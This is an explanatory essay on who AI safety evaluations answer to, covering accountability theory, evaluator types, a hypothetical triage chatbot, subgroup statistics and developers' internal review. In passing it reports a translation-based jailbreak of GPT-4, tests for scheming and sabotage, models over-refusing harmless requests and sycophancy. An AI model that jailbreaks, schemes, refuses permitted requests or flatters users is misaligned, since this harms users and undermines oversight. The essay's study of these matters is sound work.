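# Accountability in AI Safety Evaluation: Whom Assessments Serve and How Affected People Can Shape Them

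## What it means for a safety evaluation to be accountable, and to whom

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a structured test or review meant to show what harm the model could do and how well its developer has guarded against it. Developers evaluate their own models, and government institutes, universities, non-profit groups and commercial testing firms evaluate them too. The results inform decisions about whether to release, buy, insure or regulate a model. These decisions affect people such as patients whose hospitals use the model and defendants whose judges use it, many of whom neither choose the tests nor see the results. Asking whether an evaluation is accountable means asking who has to answer for it, to whom, and what happens if the answer is a bad one.

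### What evaluators look for

In most tests of a model, researchers give it a set of questions or scenarios and study its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that some tests measure what a model can do and others look for bad behaviour, while a separate kind of evaluation examines the company's safety procedures. A capability test might measure whether a model can break into a computer network. A behaviour test, or propensity evaluation, measures how likely the model is to act in a certain way, such as giving a false report of its own work. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also distinguishes red teaming and human uplift studies. In red teaming, testers attack a system to find its weak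 points. Human uplift studies compare what people can do with a model's help with what they can do using, say, an internet search.

Reviews of company practice are based on the idea that test scores leave a lot out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outsiders to examine how a company protects its models from theft, uses them internally and makes safety decisions, since a model can do harm even if the company never sells it. They also define terms that the field often uses loosely. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that operates it. Verification checks whether one specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. In an audit, which is more demanding, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to assure others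 that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, adds that somebody must define the requirements before the audit begins. Many AI researchers use "audit" more broadly, and would include a newspaper's investigation of a system already in use.

If an evaluation finds that a model is very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may add safeguards so that the model refuses certain requests from the general public. If the model misbehaves, the developer may delay its release or disclose the misbehaviour in the system card, the report on testing that often accompanies a new model. Businesses and public bodies choosing a model rely on the developer's reports and whatever outsiders have published. This evidence has a known weakness. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood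 Research told NPR that it is hard to make sure results mean much beyond the specific settings of the test.

### Actor, forum and consequence

"Accountability" is used even more loosely than "audit". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared the concept to a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He was writing about the European Union, but researchers who study algorithms have since widely adopted his definition.

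An accountability relationship has an actor, who must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, the specific person or body that receives the explanation, such as a minister, court, parliament or journalist. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough, even without possible consequences. Bovens disagrees, because the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. Consequences can include fines, a ruined reputation or a blocked decision. The forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot force an agency to act, but a parliament that reads the ombudsman's findings can put pressure on the minister.

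When a developer publishes its test results, it gives an account, but publication alone does not make it accountable. Bovens requires an explanation that the actor feels obliged to give and that goes to a specific forum. A system card that a company writes at its own discretion, for whoever cares to read it, meets neither condition. Its readers have no right to a reply, and nobody in particular has the job of deciding whether the results are good enough. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) likewise concludes that, in machine learning, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. Transparency is still worth having, and *Accountability Capture* (2025) treats any record-keeping, including a system's technical logs, as potential support for accountability if the records help somebody give an account to a forum.

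Bovens also distinguishes participation from accountability. Consultation gives people input before a decision, while accountability comes afterwards, when decision-makers justify what they did and others judge it. A developer could invite patients to help write its test questions and still owe them no explanation when the product fails. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap among governments. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of Kenya running a model. The Kenyans contributed a good deal and were credited as co-authors, but that did not give them authority over the test.

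Bovens's list of forums for public bodies suggests who could act as the forum for an AI evaluation. It includes political forums such as parliaments, courts, administrative forums such as inspectors and auditors, professional peers, and social forums made up of interest groups, clients and other stakeholders. People affected by an AI system will mostly belong to social forums. Bovens has doubts about these because they often lack any means to judge or punish.

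Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) try to repair this in *A relationship and not a thing* by adding the public to the relationship. They argue that a regulator that deals only with developers tends to drift towards the developers' priorities, so the public must also be able to make demands on the regulator, chiefly through the courts. In their view, accountability is meaningful only if affected people have a formal way to demand changes to a system. This standard is stricter than Bovens's 2007 definition, under which a developer that answers fully to a regulator is accountable even if the patient has no say.

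### First, second and third parties

AI evaluators are usually classified by their contractual relationship with the developer. In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model. In a second-party evaluation, the developer contracts an outsider. This includes embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with nearly the same access as staff. A third-party evaluator has no contract with the developer and no financial tie to it. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, give the newsroom ProPublica as an example. Its journalists analysed a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and they had no obligation to the company that sold it.

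Internal teams have the best access but seldom publish their findings, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the testing non-profit Humane Intelligence, said that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

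The label "third-party" is therefore desirable, and people apply it loosely. When pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, funded an audit of its own software, it marketed it as a third-party audit. Many members of the research community that had published the study objected in an open letter, citing the funding and the several pymetrics employees among the co-authors. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, applies the term to outsiders whom a developer engages, even when their task is to add capacity during a busy period of testing. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) keeps to the contract test and counts regulators, journalists, users and affected communities as third parties.

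ISO/IEC's vocabulary comes from product certification and sorts evaluators by control and interest. A second party there is someone with a user's interest in the product. The two schemes agree at the ends and come apart in the middle:

| Who runs the evaluation | AI auditing, after *Who Audits the Auditors?* | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | First party | First party |
| A consultant whom the developer hires and controls | Second party | First party |
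| A laboratory that the developer pays but does not control | Second party | Third party |
| A consumer group, or a regulator protecting consumers | Third party | Second party |
| A buyer testing a product before purchase | No clear place | Second party |
| A university researcher with no ties | Third party | Third party |

A purchasing manager who learned the term "second-party evaluation" from buying medical equipment could take it to mean a test done on the buyer's behalf, but an AI developer would mean a test that the developer arranged.

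### Four roles

To work out whom an evaluation serves, it helps to ask separately who commissions it, who uses the result, who is tested on, and who is harmed if the result is wrong. Agreeing on a label for the evaluator would not settle this. In the pymetrics case, the company commissioned the audit, and employers thinking of buying the software could use it. The auditors ran the software on deliberately biased data, so no job applicants had to take part, but applicants would have missed out on jobs if the tool was bad.

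People most often confuse bearing the harm with being tested on. An evaluation tests a model, but it can also involve people as volunteers in an uplift study, patients in a pilot, or the source of the records used as test data. Volunteers have usually signed a consent form, while people affected by the finished product may not even know it exists.

### An invented case: the hospital chatbot

In this hypothetical example, a hospital wants a chatbot to question people arriving at its emergency department and sort them by urgency. The developer has published a test in which the chatbot correctly sorted 93% of 1,000 written cases into urgent and not urgent. The hospital buys the chatbot because of that result. Months later, a woman describes her symptoms in a way that none of the test cases covered. The chatbot classifies her as not urgent, she waits five hours, and the delay causes her lasting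 harm.

The developer commissioned and ran the test, the hospital used the result, and the woman bears the harm. Former patients were also, in a loose sense, test subjects, because their anonymised records became the test cases.

Most of Bovens's elements are present, or could be, between the developer and the hospital. The hospital can ask how the developer chose its cases, judge the answers, and refuse to buy. This makes it a real forum, at least until it signs, after which its power depends on the contract. But it needs to know what to ask. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on the website of Canada's industry ministry, advises evaluators to state why they developed a test and which contexts the results apply to. With that information, the hospital would have known whether the cases resembled its own patients.

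It should also examine what the 93% consists of. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 cases were truly urgent, and that the chatbot missed 8 of them and wrongly sent 62 others to the front of the queue. Those 70 errors give the score of 93%. On a more cautious setting, it might have missed only 2 urgent cases but sent 200 others forward, for 202 errors and a score of about 80%. The setting with the better score leaves four times as many urgent patients waiting. It isn't obvious which setting is right, because false alarms also delay people who need a doctor, but the hospital has its own reason to prefer fewer false alarms, since they take up staff. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science discusses the same trade-off in hiring software, where an employer may care more about catching every strong candidate or about filtering out weak ones. In its guide, the Network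 advises evaluators to consider the objectives of the business, which is sensible when serving a client but doesn't account for patients, who are not the client.

The hospital is also an actor. It answers to its board and, if the law covers such software, to a health regulator. Both can ask questions and impose consequences, but they will probably ask about the hospital's conduct, such as whether it followed its purchasing rules and checked that somebody had tested the product. The hospital can answer those questions rather well by citing the published 93%.

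The patient is left out at the first step, when the developer gives its account to a buyer, and no later step reliably includes her. She is not the developer's customer, so its contract does not require it to explain anything to her. She could not question the test, had no part in judging whether 93% was good enough, and had no way to refuse. The hospital will often stand in for her, much as a parliament stands in for voters when it questions a minister, but voters can remove their representatives, and a patient who arrives by ambulance did not choose the hospital.

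After the injury she can complain or sue. She then faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where an outsider cannot work out who contributed what to a bad outcome. The developer says the department was unlike the one it had in mind, while the hospital says it relied on the developer's figures. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that developers cannot find every critical flaw, particularly when customers use a system in settings nobody considered during development, which would support part of the developer's defence. To get further she needs documents, but Metcalf and colleagues observe that developers largely control those. They add that American courts often do not recognise harms from computation as ones they can remedy.

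### Whose interests an evaluation should serve

The case does not settle whom the test should have served. One answer is the developer, because it can change the model before anyone encounters it, and a test built around its engineers' needs finds faults while they are still easy to fix. Another is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model on people, because it makes the last decision before the model reaches them. Brundage and colleagues point out that few deployers could evaluate an advanced model alone, so a shared, independent assessment spares each of them an investigation that most would do badly.

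Governments have a claim to accountability because they can compel developers to comply with their decisions. A regulator can keep a product out of every hospital, not just one, so it needs evidence that can support such a decision. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), presents better measurement as a foundation for governments' and businesses' ability to assess AI. The general public's claim rests on its exposure to risk. If a model helps a criminal attack a power grid, the people who lose electricity may have no dealings with the model's developer. Brundage and colleagues stress that outsiders live with outcomes they can do little to scrutinise or contest.

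Another group is the people most exposed to harm, whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues want auditors to involve directly. The best reason for putting them first is that an average over everyone can look excellent even when the errors fall mostly on a few people, and everyone else can accept that result without being harmed by it.

These interests often coincide, since nobody gains from a chatbot that misses heart attacks. They conflict over how to balance different kinds of error, how long to keep testing and how much to publish. Brundage and colleagues concede that an audit meant to improve safety sometimes needs a different design from one meant to give investors and buyers confidence. Evaluators have to choose between such purposes before they see the results, because a test's purpose shapes which benchmarks they include and how they score them.

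## Who decides what is tested and what counts as safe

Before anyone runs a safety test, someone has to decide which harms to look for, whose use of the model to imitate, what to count as a failure, how many failures to tolerate and how to combine the results. Employees of a developer or evaluator usually make these decisions, which shift risk from some people to others even though most of them look technical. Abdu and Jacobs argue in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that measures of safety or output quality stand for loosely defined social ideas with differing political origins, even though they sound objective.

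### Which harms

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest count of which social harms evaluators report on. The later version of the study compares 186 reports that developers published alongside new models with 248 sources published after release, up from 183 in the first version. The abstract describes all 248 as third-party, but 17 come entirely from developers and another 20 mix a developer's results for its own model with results for its rivals' models, leaving 211 that are fully third-party. The researchers found the sources between July and October 2025 by searching developers' websites, peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards (public rankings of models).

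Sixteen volunteers with a background in AI research scored the reports from 0 to 3 on each of seven topics. A report got 0 if it had nothing on the topic and 1 if it had only a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias. It got 2 if it gave a concrete result but little about the method, such as a score on a named benchmark, and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to understand the test properly or repeat it. The scale was slightly different for environmental and financial costs, where a report could get 1 for details of the hardware. Pairs of volunteers independently scored 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

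Part of the gap between developers' average score of 0.77 and outsiders' 2.64 comes from the study's design. A developer's release report scores zero on every topic it omits, while an outside study enters the data only if it covers a topic. The researchers also kept only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to describe their methods. A fairer comparison, using the published figures, counts only the topics developers addressed. At release, they left about two-thirds of the topics blank and averaged 0.56, which works out at about 1.7 on the topics they covered. The gap is smaller but still large. Developers often skip a topic, and when they do address one, they usually say little about how they tested it.

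| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

The last row has a zero because outsiders can't learn from a model how many moderators a company hired, or in which countries, though they can probe it for stereotypes. Energy use is hard to assess from outside too, but less so. Outsiders also favour famous models, mostly American and then Chinese, so people may rely on a less popular model that nobody has examined.

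Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people, five of them at for-profit companies and the others at non-profits, universities and a civil society group. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". An academic said that companies concentrate on toxic output because they already manage it as a reputational risk, which they mostly don't do for bias and unequal performance. This fits the table, where sensitive content is the topic both developers and outsiders cover most. A chatbot that uses a slur is more likely to produce an embarrassing screenshot than one that gives slightly worse answers to speakers of a minority dialect.

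The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The first figure covers only four models, but developers clearly knew how to publish this information and mostly stopped. An interviewee at one company called the environment "a touchy subject". The average score for bias reporting also fell, from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, but it recovered to 1.09 the following quarter, so that trend is less certain. An interviewee at another company, citing the political climate, said that bias was "something we downplay". *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on a much wider range of disclosures, also found a decline, from an average of 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025.

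Reuel and colleagues measured how much a report discloses, not the quality of the test. A thoroughly documented bias test that recognised only two genders could still score 3. Their sample leans towards prominent models, all ten interviewees were based in Europe or North America, and some of the co-authors had worked on models or evaluations in the data. The study also excluded joint evaluations by developers and bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, because these cover other subjects such as biological weapons. It therefore can't show whether testing for catastrophes has displaced testing for social harms.

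### Whose language, and what counts as a failure

Developers often say they evaluated a model "across" some number of languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) checked about twenty datasets for their coverage of Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that the data for individual languages routinely failed to support such claims. Coverage was mostly worse for languages with less digital text.

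The choice of test languages can greatly affect which safety problems an evaluation finds. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave models the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages that more than 1.2 billion people speak. The safety verdicts agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. Some models refused harmless requests in less common scripts, while others gave harmful answers. An English-only test would have found neither problem, and a developer whose paying customers mostly write in English has little commercial reason to test in other languages.

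English speakers also have a stake in this. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which researchers got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 79% of the time by translating harmful English requests into languages with little training data. That model is now old, but any attacker with a translation tool can try the same method, whatever language the victim speaks. Translating English tests would not fully close the gap, because researchers working on Chinese models identified kinds of risk, including culturally specific misinformation, that English benchmarks did not cover.

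The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of language. According to *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), existing multilingual benchmarks measure safety only by whether the model refuses. On a benchmark containing only harmful requests, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Such a model may suit a company worried about bad publicity, but it would not help someone asking in Hausa whether a child's fever is dangerous. Measuring only refusal also misses sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear.

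Accuracy can also mislead because it depends on how common true cases are, so *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) separates it from sensitivity, the share of true cases that a system catches. In the invented hospital test, only 50 of the 1,000 patients were truly urgent. A chatbot that classified everybody as not urgent would have missed all 50 and still scored 95% for accuracy, higher than the 93% score the hospital relied on when it bought its chatbot.

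People who agree on a measure may still disagree about the threshold, the result at which a model passes or fails. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, imagines regulators trying to set one for scheming, in which a model deceives people in pursuit of its own goals. Safety advocates would say that a model had failed once testers got it to scheme at all. Critics of regulation would reply that the testers had used a toy scenario and practically told the model to scheme. A numerical threshold is easier to define for ordinary errors, but somebody still has to choose it, and a company that loses sales with each month of delay will tend to tolerate more errors than the people affected by them.

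### What an average hides

Suppose that a system passes if it fails no more than 2% of the time. For 5% of its users, who belong to one group, it fails 20% of the time. For everyone else it fails 1% of the time. The average is

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1% + 0.95% = 1.95%

and the system passes. If each of 10,000 people uses it once, the 500 people in the group suffer 100 failures and the other 9,500 suffer 95. One user in twenty belongs to the group, and the group bears more than half of the failures.

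The average also gives the developer little reason to help the group. Halving the group's failure rate lowers the average to 1.45%. Halving the rate for everyone else lowers it to about 1.48%, which is nearly as good and may well be easier because the developer has more data on them. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on AI-simulated survey respondents, also notes that the largest groups dominate any figure for the whole sample. It recommends reporting the worst-off group's result next to the average.

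Reporting results for each group would take little extra work in this example. A random test of 1,000 users would include about 50 members of the group, and the system would fail about 10 of them. *Detection and Validation* reports each group's results with a Wilson interval, a standard way to show the uncertainty around a percentage. For 10 failures out of 50, the 95% interval runs from 11% to 33%, so even the low end is far above 2%. The evaluator needs no extra test cases, only a record of who belongs to the group (which may raise privacy problems) and a rule requiring someone to publish the breakdown.

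Showing that a system is safe for a small group takes a much larger sample than exposing a high failure rate. If an evaluator tests 30 members and sees no failures, the confidence interval for the failure rate still reaches 11%. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness* warns that a subgroup of thirty can't support a strong claim in either direction. That is slightly too pessimistic about detecting failures, since thirty people would usually be enough to expose a failure rate of 20%, but it is right about showing safety. If 1% of the group's cases fail, the evaluator needs about 750 cases before the whole interval falls below 2%. A random sample would need 15,000 people to include 750 members of this group. Recruiting from the group deliberately requires fewer people, but each additional group needs about 750 more.

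A stricter rule would require every group to pass, but this can be unfair to developers. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time for everybody and is tested on 20 groups of 50 people. There is about an 85% chance that at least one group will show two or more failures, a rate of 4% or higher, by chance alone. Regulators could fix this by ignoring groups below a minimum size, but then an evaluator could avoid an awkward result by recruiting too few people from a group.

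Another option is to compare each group with everyone outside it and report only the gaps that chance is unlikely to explain. *Detection and Validation* does this with a Bonferroni correction, which raises the standard of proof as the number of comparisons grows. Without it, 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The correction protects the developer from false accusations, but it also makes real gaps harder to establish, especially for the smallest groups. For a safety test, it seems better to publish every group's figure with its interval and use the correction only for formal findings of disparity.

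A performance gap between groups doesn't always mean that the developer did something wrong. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that does as well as possible for every group will not generally do equally well for all of them, because the underlying data differ. Elderly patients with several illnesses may be harder for any system or nurse to sort, so it makes sense to compare the chatbot with what those patients would otherwise get. Hiding the figure would still be hard to justify, because a 20% failure rate harms the same number of people whatever the cause.

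None of these rules helps a group if nobody thought to record who belongs to it. Age, sex, language and disability can combine into hundreds of groups, and no evaluator can afford to include 750 people from each. People who have had trouble with a system may know what to check, which is one reason to involve them in designing the test.

### Catastrophic risks and harms already happening

Evaluators with limited staff also have to choose between harms that differ greatly in scale and likelihood. Some look for signs that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control, while others look for discrimination, bad medical advice or false accusations. Their disagreement about which harms to prioritize is partly about whose safety counts.

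The case for putting catastrophes first is that everyone is exposed to them. An engineered pandemic would reach people who had never used the model, and the poorest would probably have the least protection and the worst medical care. On this view, a test that prevents such a pandemic serves people with little power better than a test aimed at any one group could. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) responds with the risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

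In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made the best-known case on the other side. They noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. According to the summary in Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, that agenda could not settle what accountability companies owe or how to govern the technology. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar calls the alternative a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a model together with the institutions and people around it.

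The word "everyone" is also open to objection. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy people in richer countries rank extinction as the most important risk, and points to misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered before modern chatbots. People who already suffer one harm can reasonably doubt that a test for a different harm, chosen elsewhere, was designed with them in mind, though the test may still be useful to them.

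There is little evidence on whether one kind of testing crowds out the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but there was no such effect in the third and largest experiment.

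The experiments are good evidence that ordinary people can worry about more than one thing, but poor evidence about budgets, because a laboratory with ten evaluators can't assign all ten to both subjects, however concerned everybody is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can push documented harms out of view.

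Britain is a more direct case. When the government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised that it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation, through to the most extreme" (quoted in The Independent). In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He cited the growth in capabilities that matter for national security and the public's expectations of such a body. He said his department would continue to work on bias through a competition for solutions to discrimination and its programme on AI assurance. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was among those who objected in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned'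 as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The worry about crowding out has some basis, since a government did narrow what its main testing body looks for. But the institute's new priorities included fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which already have victims. Kyle separated crime and security from discrimination more than he separated future harms from present ones. His appeal to public expectations is also questionable, because the people Hoes and Gilardi surveyed consistently worried more about AI's immediate harms, including bias, than about existential ones.

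*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that critics who make the distraction argument would have to show that attention to extinction produces some effect, such as more investment in AI or more influence for technology executives, and that this effect draws effort away from present harms. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could draw effort away in this way. But it doubts that talk of extinction is what gives them their influence, and adds that many people who worry about extinction also want stronger oversight now. Interviews by Reuel and colleagues also cast doubt on the distraction argument. When the interviewees explained why companies neglect bias and the environment, they cited politics, reputation, missing methods and a lack of staff, and nobody quoted in the study blamed biosecurity tests.

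*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without first sorting the efforts into camps. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds considerable overlap in what the two sides want and suggests joint research. Both proposals are sensible, but an evaluator who agrees with them still has to decide which tests to run next month. A test's merits depend on how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how much the test would reduce it, and the two sides disagree about how likely the harms are.

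### The pull towards dramatic results

Leicht thinks incentives distort the choice of what to test, even among people who take catastrophic risk seriously. His undated essay cites OpenAI's o1 model and SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, both from 2024. He argues that journalists and social media users spread findings that a new model can do something frightening. Findings about how often the model would do it are harder to publicise, because a headline draws almost as much attention if the rate is 1% as if it is 50%. Evaluators therefore feel pressure to favour dramatic capability tests over propensity tests and studies of narrower harms.

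Developers benefit too, in his account. A company that claims to be close to human-level AI gains from a report that its model can plan and deceive, and evidence that a model is dangerous at hacking is also evidence that it is good at hacking. The company can encourage such findings through the access it grants and the results it features in its system card. In the interviews by Reuel and colleagues, however, companies avoided publishing anything that made them look bad. The two accounts can both be true if companies treat dangerous capabilities differently from failures such as biased answers, because a dangerous capability suggests that the product is powerful and a biased answer suggests only that it is faulty.

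One reply to Leicht is that much outside research doesn't follow this pattern. Reuel and colleagues counted 465 outside results on bias and 386 on unequal performance, few of which brought anyone wide recognition. But many came from academics, who publish for other academics, while Leicht is mainly describing specialist organisations that depend on political and media attention and face separate pressures from their funding. Another reply is that capability tests have to come first for some dangers. If a criminal asks a model for help with an attack, the criminal supplies the intent, so the danger depends on whether the model can and will help. Leicht partly accepts this. For misuse, he wants evaluators to keep testing capability but also to explain how much harm the model's help would add. He calls for more propensity testing mainly for cases where the model itself might misbehave.

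He also doesn't put all the blame on evaluators, since the media and developers reward the results they like. He worries more that developers keep releasing models despite alarming findings. If a model causes no disaster after such a warning, opponents of regulation can cite it the next time evaluators raise an alarm. He suggests that evaluators, or some neutral body, attach a recommendation to each result, from releasing without limits to not releasing at all, and state whether the finding concerns this model or the direction in which models are heading. People would still dispute the thresholds, but someone would at least have to say whether the model had crossed one. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) addresses the separate problem of who should write the tests. It proposes criteria for dividing that work among governments, companies and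 outside organisations, and identifies the conflict of interest when companies assess themselves as one of the main difficulties.

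## Evaluations that developers run on their own models

A developer is always the first to test its own model, because nobody else has access until the developer grants it. Its staff choose the tests, run them and write up the results, and its executives decide how to respond. The largest developers have added internal reviewers and published rules to limit this conflict of interest. The accountability this creates depends on what each reviewer can do about a bad result.

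### From the test plan to the release decision

The process starts with a safety framework, a public document in which the developer lists the dangers it will test for and the results that would require it to add safeguards. In the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. A model rated "High" on any of them needed adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needed them during development too.

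Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company can and does amend. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes made since the previous report, including new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and new rules on who reviews the risk reports. There can be good reasons to change a threshold, since people wrote the early ones before anyone knew much about the models they would apply to. But anyone checking whether a model has crossed a threshold also has to check whether Anthropic has changed it.

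After testing, a second internal team may review the results. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) names Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team as the internal reviewer of that report, which assessed the risk that a model would deliberately undermine its developer's work. (METR, or Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a Berkeley non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced models.) The same team also reviewed a later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR (2026). Internal reviewers like these can read everything and tell the report's writers that their argument is weak, but other people make the decision.

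Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information, and the board can reverse the decision. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic has since changed parts of this procedure. Its August report has a section on review before a model is used inside the company, which can happen long before any release. One model in that report, Model 2, may never be released to the public.

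Finally, developers publish their results in a system card for a new model or in a risk report. A risk report covers all the company's relevant models up to a certain date, including unreleased ones, and argues for a conclusion about how dangerous they are. In August, Anthropic based its case about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) on eight claims. These included that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably mitigate much of the remaining harm. The seventh claim was that the company's own threat modelling is sufficient, so Anthropic was vouching for its choice of questions as well as its answers. In another section, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the assessment.

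| Stage | Who receives the account | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the framework | Executives and the board, then anyone who reads it | Executives and the board can change it; readers can criticise it |
| Testing and internal review | Colleagues on a review team | Question the evidence and record disagreement |
| Recommendation and decision | OpenAI's advisory group and chief executive; Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer | Approve, delay or require more safeguards |
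| Oversight | The board, and at Anthropic also the Trust | Ask for information; OpenAI's board can reverse the decision |
| Publication | Customers, researchers, journalists and the public | Criticise, or refuse to buy |

The board comes closest to a forum in Bovens's sense, since it can question the executives, judge their answers and overrule them. But the directors are responsible for the company's success as well as its conduct, and to outsiders they look like part of the actor. The hospital that wants a chatbot appears only in the bottom row. In theory its patients do too, since any member of the public could read the system card.

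### What developers can do that outsiders can't

Developers have good reasons to test their own models. Their staff can examine training records, versions of a model without safeguards and logs of how people use it. They can also work quickly. Anthropic's August report covered a period ending on 15 July. Anthropic published it 30 days after that date, and METR's review of one section came out 113 days after it.

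Some results also need to stay secret. A full account of how a model helped with a step in making a pathogen would help an attacker. And only the developer can retrain the model, add a filter or cancel the release.

An episode in the August report shows that a developer can know about failures that outside testers would miss. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in The Next Web, recounts that the classifiers did not run on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. An outsider testing the public product would have found them working and had no reason to suspect a gap. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing alarming things it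 did not have to reveal, provided it isn't silently leaving out the worst, though readers cannot check this. The lapse also lasted eleven months under the internal controls that were supposed to prevent it.

Most of these advantages aren't unique to employees. A developer can give outsiders access and bind them to secrecy by contract. Only the power to fix the fault has to stay with the developer. This is a strong argument for developers to test their own models, but it gives little support for letting them be the only judges of the results.

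### An earlier design for internal audits

In January 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The paper proposes a five-stage method for companies to audit their own AI systems, drawing on aviation, medicine and finance, where companies routinely audit themselves before a product can hurt anyone. It illustrates the method with an imaginary company whose clients want a photo booth triggered by smiles and a tool for sorting phone calls about suspected child abuse.

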